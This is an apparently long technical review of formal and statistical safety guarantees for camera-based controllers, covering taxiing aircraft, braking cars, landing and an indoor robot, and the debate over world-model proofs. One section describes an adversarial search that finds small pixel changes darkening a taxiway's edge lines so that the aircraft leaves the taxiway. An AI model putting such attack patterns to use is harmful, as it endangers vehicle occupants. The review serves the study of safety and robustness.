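An alarm for unusual images doesn't need the true state. If it detects dusk, the vehicle can slow down or hand over control before the daytime bound fails. But to show that the alarm misses fewer than one dusk drive in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 dusk drives on which it never fails. Offline checks, such as the one by Peper and colleagues for interval Markov models, can reveal a shift before the vehicle enters service in a new environment, but they too need labelled data from that environment.

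The most dependable remedy is to restrict the operational design domain to conditions with enough data. The landing study in an earlier section did this by removing combinations of light and sun angle until its contract was correct. Mitra and colleagues note that such a search is sure to end only if it always keeps at least one condition where the system works. Restriction alone isn't enough for a statistical bound, because the mix of the remaining conditions can still change. Calibrating separately in each condition solves this if the vehicle can tell which condition applies.

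Waymo's record has similar limits. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a perception bound holds on at least 95 per cent of snowy drives, engineers would need at least 59 such drives without a violation, each with an independent record of the true state. To show with the same confidence that the bound fails on fewer than one snowy drive in a million, they would need about three million drives without a violation.

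## Where do camera-based controllers fail in closed-loop tests?

A closed-loop test runs the finished controller on images from a simulator or a real camera, so it can reveal failures on images that a proof leaves out. In tests of taxiing aircraft, the most studied case, controllers have failed in dim light, at runway intersections, when a painted marking resembled the centre line, and after tiny changes to the pixels. Most of these conditions are missing from the images that Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof covers.

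### Boeing's system in 4,000 runs

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's TaxiNet in the X-Plane simulator using VerifAI, a toolkit that draws test scenes from a written description and scores the vehicle's behaviour in each. At first, Boeing didn't tell the team which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about the network's weak points. The published figures are for a copy of the network that the team later trained themselves.

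Each run lasted 30 seconds and started at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, with one of six cloud types and sometimes rain. The aircraft started anywhere along 2,000 m of runway, up to 8 m from the centre line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. A run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the line in the first ten seconds and then stayed within that distance. Only 55 per cent of just over 4,000 runs passed, and in 9 per cent the aircraft left the runway.

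Plotting the results against each condition revealed two causes of failure. The aircraft consistently failed in early-morning light. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where an intersecting runway interrupts the markings.

The third cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. On clear afternoons, performance varied strongly with the time of day, although the runway was bright. When Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

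They also reran the failed tests with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of them passed, so perception caused every failure. A tyre mark on the runway had so little effect that they dropped it from the tests, even though skid marks are a standard example of a condition that might mislead such a network. This suggests that it's hard to guess which conditions matter without testing.

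Katz and colleagues' proof could not have revealed a failure at the intersection because its generator's training images come from a 200 m stretch that starts about 300 m down the runway. The proof also covers the small taxiing network, not Boeing's.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' probabilistic model concerns Boeing's network, but it can include these errors only if its test images include those that cause them. If the images came evenly from 2,000 m of runway, about 7.5 per cent would show the intersection. The model would then spread the errors over the whole run, whereas a real aircraft would encounter them one after another.

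### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues trained three new versions of the network on images from their own test scenes, using the same number of images as for the original:

| Training images | Runs passed | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

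The more varied images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the intersection was harder to fix. With extra images from the intersection, the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centre line there. This version also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two new ones.

Training an already retrained network further with 20 per cent more general images raised its pass rate from 82 to 85 per cent, but adding the same number of intersection images lowered it to 73 per cent. Engineers therefore have to repeat all the tests after retraining, including those that the old network passed.

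Engineers who retrain a network also have to repeat any proof that bounds its commands, because the old bounds don't apply to the new weights. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions of a network as an open question.

### Small changes to every pixel

Julian and colleagues tested the small taxiing network with an earlier steering rule. They looked for a sequence of image changes, one per second, that would take the aircraft more than 10 m from the centre line. Searching over 128 separate pixel changes at every step would be impractical, so they divided the task in two:

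1. A network verifier finds the pattern that turns the rudder furthest in a given direction, with no pixel changing by more than δ on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A search program tries different sequences of directions and values of δ in the simulator, and favours those that cause a failure with small changes.

With δ at 0.027, the search found no failure, though this doesn't prove that none exists. At 0.028, about seven of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 seconds. At 0.04, it left after 11 seconds.

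At 0.035, pushing the aircraft constantly in one direction wasn't enough. The successful sequence turned it right, then sharply left across the centre line. Random changes of the same size never moved it more than 5 m from the line, even though Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 patterns at each step and used the one with the greatest effect.

The harmful patterns darkened the taxiway's edge lines. They worked best when the aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two dashes. The same strategy failed to push the aircraft off the taxiway from starting points where it crossed at a dash.

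The search was meant to find the most likely failures, but its measure of likelihood depends only on δ. Random noise would almost never form such a precise pattern, though a deliberate attack could, and worn edge lines might have a similar effect.

Katz and colleagues' proof covers views of the gaps between dashes, but not these added pixel changes. The changes are small compared with the generator's typical error of 0.041 per pixel. The generator's errors are probably less harmful because nobody chose them to mislead the controller, but a small average pixel error still doesn't rule out a failure.

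### A map of the failing states

Random tests often miss failures that require a precise starting position. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore map the failing states systematically:

1. They place the simulated aircraft at each of about a million grid points, which combine crosstrack position, heading and distance along the runway from 100 to 250 m.
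2. At each point they render the camera image, run the network and record the command.
3. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, described earlier for bounded perception errors, works backwards from the runway's edge to find the states from which these commands lead off the runway.
4. They repeat the calculation with perfect estimates. Any additional failing states in the first map are due to perception.

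This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 68 days to simulate a run from every grid point. The map is approximate because the method has no images from between the grid points.

Many of the failures due to perception began with the aircraft near the edge of the runway and pointing outwards. In that position, little of the runway is in view and the estimates have large errors. More states failed to the right of the centre line than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the line.

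Another group of failures began about 110 m along the runway in the morning. The network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line, so the aircraft steered towards it and left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same state. It also taxied successfully at 9 pm, when the marking was too dark to cause the error. But darkness caused failures elsewhere, such as 190 m along the runway, where the centre line was barely visible. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the marking failure once.

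This controller appears to be the one in Katz and colleagues' proof. The runway and steering rule are the same, and Chakraborty and Bansal refer to that study for details of the network's training. If both studies measure distance from the same end of the runway, the misleading marking is almost 200 m before the stretch that supplied the generator's training images. The proof can then be correct for the images it covers even though the aircraft fails nearby.

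The verifier might have caught this failure if the training data had included images from around the marking and the generator had reproduced the marking well enough. The failures near the edges differ because the proof had already left many states there undecided.

### Other runways and weather

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extend the map to five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. A grid over all these conditions would be much larger, so they train a neural network to approximate the map from about a million samples. They use a separate approximation for each runway because training one for all five was unstable.

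Clouds and the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference on the runway from the earlier study, although shadows had caused many of the failures of Boeing's network. A condition that causes failures in one network may therefore be harmless to another that does the same job. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the result for clouds to averaging pixels before the image reaches the network.

The map also provides labels of safe and failing images, which are used to train an alarm that hands control to a fallback controller when it detects a failing image. Conformal prediction, calibrated only on failing images, limits the probability that the alarm misses one. Like other conformal bounds, this limit may not hold after a distribution shift.

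### An indoor robot

Chakraborty and Bansal also tested a wheeled robot that must reach a goal in an office without hitting anything. Its network, a modified version of the standard image-recognition model ResNet-50, takes 224×224-pixel colour images. The robot has access to its exact position and speed, and the network only outputs the next point to drive towards.

The robot clipped the corner of a table, tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, and drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible. In one place, the network chose a point inside a solid wall. When Chakraborty and Bansal changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network chose a point on the open floor instead.

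A geometric proof could in principle catch the failure at the wall, because the scene it models can include the wall's exact position and colour. Habeeb and colleagues' image-invariant regions would also remove the need to analyse the large network, but they don't suit a robot that turns constantly in a furnished office.

### How the main case studies compare

| Task and study | Image | State variables | Replacement for the camera | Guarantee | Physical vehicle |
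|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, Katz and colleagues | 8×16, grey | 2 | Adversarial generator | Proof for generated images | No |
| Taxiing, Păsăreanu and colleagues | 360×200, colour | 2 | Table of error rates | Probability of failure | No |
| Braking, Cai and colleagues | 32×32, grey | 2 | Adversarial generator | Proof for generated images | No |
| Braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 32×32, colour | 2 | World model | Proof for generated images | No |
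| Landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry | 16×16, black and white | 3 | Geometric camera model | Proof for two seconds of flight | No |
| Landing, Li and colleagues | Rendered camera image | 6 | Perception contract | Proof if estimates conform | No |
| Lane keeping, Hsieh and colleagues | 512×256, colour | 3 | Perception contract | Proof if estimates conform | No |

The proofs that analyse the perception network itself all use images of at most 32×32 pixels. Studies with larger images rely instead on measured error rates or on a perception contract.

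The physical tests in earlier sections involved other tasks, such as driving a racing car with lidar and landing a quadcopter on a marked pad. Mitra and colleagues report that VerifAI has also helped test a full-size autonomous car on the road, but those tests provide no proof. In the newest braking study, from September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step. For taxiing, Julian and colleagues suggested in 2020 that tests with a real aircraft on a taxiway could show how accurate the simulator is.

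## Can learned perception be formally verified, or only statistically assured?

Every proof about a camera-based vehicle relies on an assumption about what the camera sees, and researchers disagree about how much such a proof establishes. Some think nobody can prove perception correct. Others think engineers can prove it correct relative to a model of the camera, just as other engineering proofs are relative to a model. A third group would prove what it can about the control side, measure the perception network's performance, and report the two results together.

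### The true state is not in the image

Analysing the network alone can't show that its distance estimates are correct, because different scenes can produce the same image and the weights contain no information about which scene is in front of the camera. By the pinhole equations, a car 20 m away looks the same size as a half-size model of it 10 m away. If everything else in view is also half the size and half as far away, the two images are identical. The network must then give the same distance for both, so it is wrong by at least 5 m in one of them.

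Mitra and colleagues reach the same conclusion about perception contracts, which they say "cannot hence be formally verified" with tools for verifying networks. This is true of the network by itself, but it doesn't rule out a proof that adds a model of the camera. If g(s, z) is the model's image for state s and latent values z, and N is the perception network, conformance to a contract M becomes:

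N(g(s, z)) is in M(s) for every allowed s and z

This is an ordinary question about two joined networks with a few inputs, and a verifier can answer it if the networks are small enough. Santa Cruz and colleagues' error bound for the road sign is a similar result. Their model assumes that all signs are the same size, which removes the ambiguity between a near sign and a large one. No analysis of the network can confirm that this assumption holds in the world.

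In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain why such assumptions are hard to write down. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they say, it may be impossible even to list the variables that the environment model should contain. If the model instead allows for almost anything, the verifier reports many failures that could never happen.

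They also doubt that anyone can write an exact specification for a component that tells people from other objects. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This avoids having to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the proof still needs the environment model to connect the true distance on the road with the image the controller receives.

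For that model, Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the vehicle can check as it drives. The two requirements conflict. An error bound of 2 m is convenient for a proof, but the vehicle can't check that bound, or a perception contract, while driving. It can use a clock and a rain sensor to check that the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon and the road is dry, but engineers then need separate evidence that the error stays within 2 m in those conditions.

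Mitra and colleagues describe a method for learning a monitor that uses only quantities the vehicle can measure to predict whether the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. Researchers have demonstrated the method on driving, taxiing and landing systems.

### Proofs relative to a model

Engineers also rely on equations that only approximate the real structure when they analyse wings and bridges. Models of flight improved as engineers compared them with measurements, and models of cameras could improve in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues take roughly this position. They hold that their guarantee applies to the real system to the extent that their camera model is accurate.

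The analogy is weaker than it looks. A model of lift depends on a few measurable quantities, such as airspeed and wing angle, and a small error in one of them usually changes the force only slightly. A camera model must include every surface that may come into view, and a small omission can change the command completely. One network for taxiing aircraft steered off the runway because of a single painted marking. Engineers can also make a beam twice as strong as the model requires. The nearest equivalent for a camera is to widen the bounds on the commands, but they soon become too wide to prove anything useful.

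A camera model that lets every pixel take any value is certain to be sound, because it contains every image a camera could record. With this model, the verifier has to allow for any command, but it still proves about 3,780 of the 10,000 braking cells safe, because in those cells the car stops in time without a braking command. If the equations of motion are correct, these proofs hold for any camera in any weather.

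Proofs for the other cells require a smaller set of images. Engineers must then show that the set still covers what the camera records, which nobody has done for a real camera outdoors.

### The wider debate about world models

The same disagreement appears in a broader debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The taxiing proof has all three. Its world model combines the equations of motion with the image generator, its specification is that the aircraft must not cross the edge of the runway, and its verifier computes reachable sets.

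Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the world model accumulate over time. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, it is right for all n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. For the braking car's 238 steps, with ε at 0.1 per cent, that probability is 79 per cent. Without assuming independence, it is at least 76 per cent.

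Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to show that its landing software had no internal faults of certain kinds. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

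Self-driving cars are Dickson's main test case. Companies have invested heavily in them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson expects at best guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Published results fit the prediction of rough approximations well, but they don't always fit the prediction of short periods. Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof holds for unlimited time, though only with generated images.

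Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is correct if the temperature does stay below 50. This also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the initial state of the world completely, because a verifier can start from a set of states. The taxiing proof, for example, starts from thousands of cells at once.

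Ammann also argues that a proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1 per cent, so the choice isn't only between certainty and a rough estimate. Martinez Suñe similarly writes, in a comment on Dickson's article, that the safety specification may contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

Engineers can put useful limits on a car's deceleration or the shape of a runway, so a critic in the comments on Ammann's reply is too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful. But the published work supports the critic for a camera on a public road.

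The strength of the objection depends on what the proof has to cover. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers the necessary world models far beyond the state of the art, but the example is a biological model that would have to predict what DNA does in the human body. A commenter on Dickson's article replies that the actual proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a machine can synthesise particular pathogens. Similarly, proving that an aircraft stays on a marked runway is much easier than proving that a car never harms anyone.

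### Monitors and backup controllers

Developers whose guarantee depends on a premise have a good reason to monitor that premise while the system operates, although the critic of Ammann's reply also says that monitoring would be pointless if they really had a guarantee. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation. The simulation represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and nobody has certified the error of this approximation. A monitor could compare the predicted motion with the real one and switch to a backup controller if they diverge.

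In black-box simplex, which Ammann also describes, the main controller doesn't need its own proof. It stays in charge only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. For the braking car, the backup could be full braking, which stops the car from 20 m/s in 25.2 m. If the verifier looks two control steps ahead, the car travels another 2 m in that time, so the backup must take over when the distance falls to 27.2 m.

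This rule makes the camera-based controller's errors harmless, but the car needs a reliable measurement of the 27.2 m. If that measurement comes from the same camera network, the original problem returns. The handwritten lidar detector described earlier is one way to avoid this.

### Proving the control side and measuring perception

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees, and they propose aiming for "provable statistical guarantees" instead. Conformal prediction is an example, because its statistical guarantee is a theorem, proved on the assumption that the data are exchangeable.

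That premise is no easier to prove than the premise that a generator covers all real images. The statistical approach does have the advantage that nobody has to describe the images.

A perception contract lets engineers combine a proof with a measurement. Suppose they have proved that an aircraft stays on the runway whenever all its estimates satisfy the contract. They then record 59 independent runs, and every estimate satisfies the contract. They can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of runs in the same conditions will satisfy the contract throughout. In all of those runs, the aircraft will stay on the runway if the model of its motion is correct.

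Engineers can also work backwards from the failure rate they can accept to the perception errors they can allow. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that derives a requirement for perception from the requirements for the whole system and the controller, including a minimum probability of success. Suppose a car needs to detect an obstacle in at least one of three frames and may fail in one approach out of 1,000. If misses are independent, the detector may miss the obstacle in 10 per cent of frames. If a miss in one frame always means a miss in all three, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent.

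The guaranteed figure can depend as much on the model as on the vehicle. Peper and colleagues tested this with the simulated target-seeking robot described earlier, changing only the width of the cells in the model:

| Cell width | Guaranteed probability of success | Median confidence that the model fits new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 41% |

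In separate tests without a distribution shift, the robot succeeded every time. The guarantee of 3.6 per cent was therefore correct but almost useless, and it was low because the model was coarse, not because the robot was unsafe. The table also shows that the two figures should stay separate, because smaller cells improve the first, while the second depends on how well the model's intervals match the new data.

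Regulators rely mainly on documents and tests. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests on tracks and public roads. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning mentions formal methods as one possible source of evidence, alongside testing and checks on the training data.

### What cheaper proofs would change

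AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of hard theorems. In 2024, Dickson already expected AI to help with proving, but considered modelling and specification harder and saw little evidence that AI would help with them.

Computer-checked proofs would be useful in this field. A proof checker would have rejected the two faulty theorem statements mentioned earlier, by Dean, Matni and colleagues and by Geng, Baldauf and colleagues. It would also have required Santa Cruz and colleagues to state their questionable Lipschitz constant for the camera as an explicit assumption.

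Proving a theorem is a different task from computing bounds for a particular network. Most of the time in the analysis of the grey braking system went to computing numerical bounds for many small pieces of the state space. An AI system could speed this up by inventing better methods, especially for attention layers. It could also help prove that the software remains sound despite 32-bit rounding errors.

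None of this would establish that the surrogate's images match those of a camera. In a computer-checked proof, this would be an assumption, which the checker would accept whether or not it is true. If proofs took no time or effort, researchers could settle the undecided cells of the colour braking system, but the result would still apply only to generated images of one simulated town.

Ammann also expects AI to help build the world models. An AI system could plausibly write detailed scene descriptions, look for missing conditions and suggest tests that might expose them. This would make a model more complete, but engineers would still have to compare it with real camera data.

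### A single network from image to command

The driving industry is moving towards systems that are harder to analyse. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift from separate modules for perception, planning and control to one network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of handwritten code with a single network. Rivian and NVIDIA are developing similar systems.

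Such a network needs no explicit estimate of the vehicle's state. An error bound, a perception contract and a table of error rates all describe the difference between the true state and the estimate, so none of them applies without an estimate.

A contract can constrain the command instead. Suppose a single network chooses the correction u directly in the earlier lane example. A car with offset y then stays within 1 m of the middle as long as u is between y − 1 and y + 1. At an offset of 0.5 m, any correction from −0.5 to 1.5 m is safe. Engineers can prove that these limits are safe without analyzing the network, then test whether its commands stay within them on images for which they know the true offset.

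When one network handles both perception and control, engineers can't analyse the two separately. If a command breaks the contract, they can't easily tell whether the network misjudged the offset or chose the wrong response. They also have to repeat the tests whenever the driving style changes.

Proofs with surrogates don't need a state estimate, because the verifier bounds the final command. For commercial systems, size is the larger problem. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, NVIDIA's open driving model, Alpamayo, has around 10 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the perception network in the colour braking proof.

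Memory adds another difficulty. The latest version of Tesla's software keeps a compressed record of the past several seconds, so its command depends on more than the present image. With m for this memory, the loop has two equations:

next state = f(s, C(h(s, e), m))

next m = G(h(s, e), m)

The verifier now has to follow every possible combination of state and memory. If the memory contained 1,000 numbers, dividing the range of each in half would produce about 10^301 cells. A contract on the command avoids this calculation, but the network then has to satisfy the contract after every possible history, and tests can cover only a small share of those histories.

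Some of these networks also output a map of the space around the car or a description of the traffic, which engineers could check for accuracy. But a correct map is evidence about the driving only if the driving commands depend on it, because a network might draw a pedestrian correctly on the driver's screen and still fail to brake.

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz keep a conventional driving system alongside the single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that a separate evaluator monitors confidence and switches to the conventional system when confidence falls. Engineers can trace and analyse the conventional system's rules. However, the network can have high confidence in a wrong output, so the evaluator may never switch. The black-box simplex design is stricter because it switches when the backup is about to lose its ability to stop the car, regardless of the main controller's confidence.

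For these systems, the published safety evidence consists mainly of fleet statistics. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised system engaged. That is about seven times the US average of 0.7 million, but only 1.7 times the figure for Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the figures indicative, because drivers may use the system on easier roads or in better weather. A person was also supervising the car and could correct its mistakes, so the figures don't show how often the network's perception was wrong.
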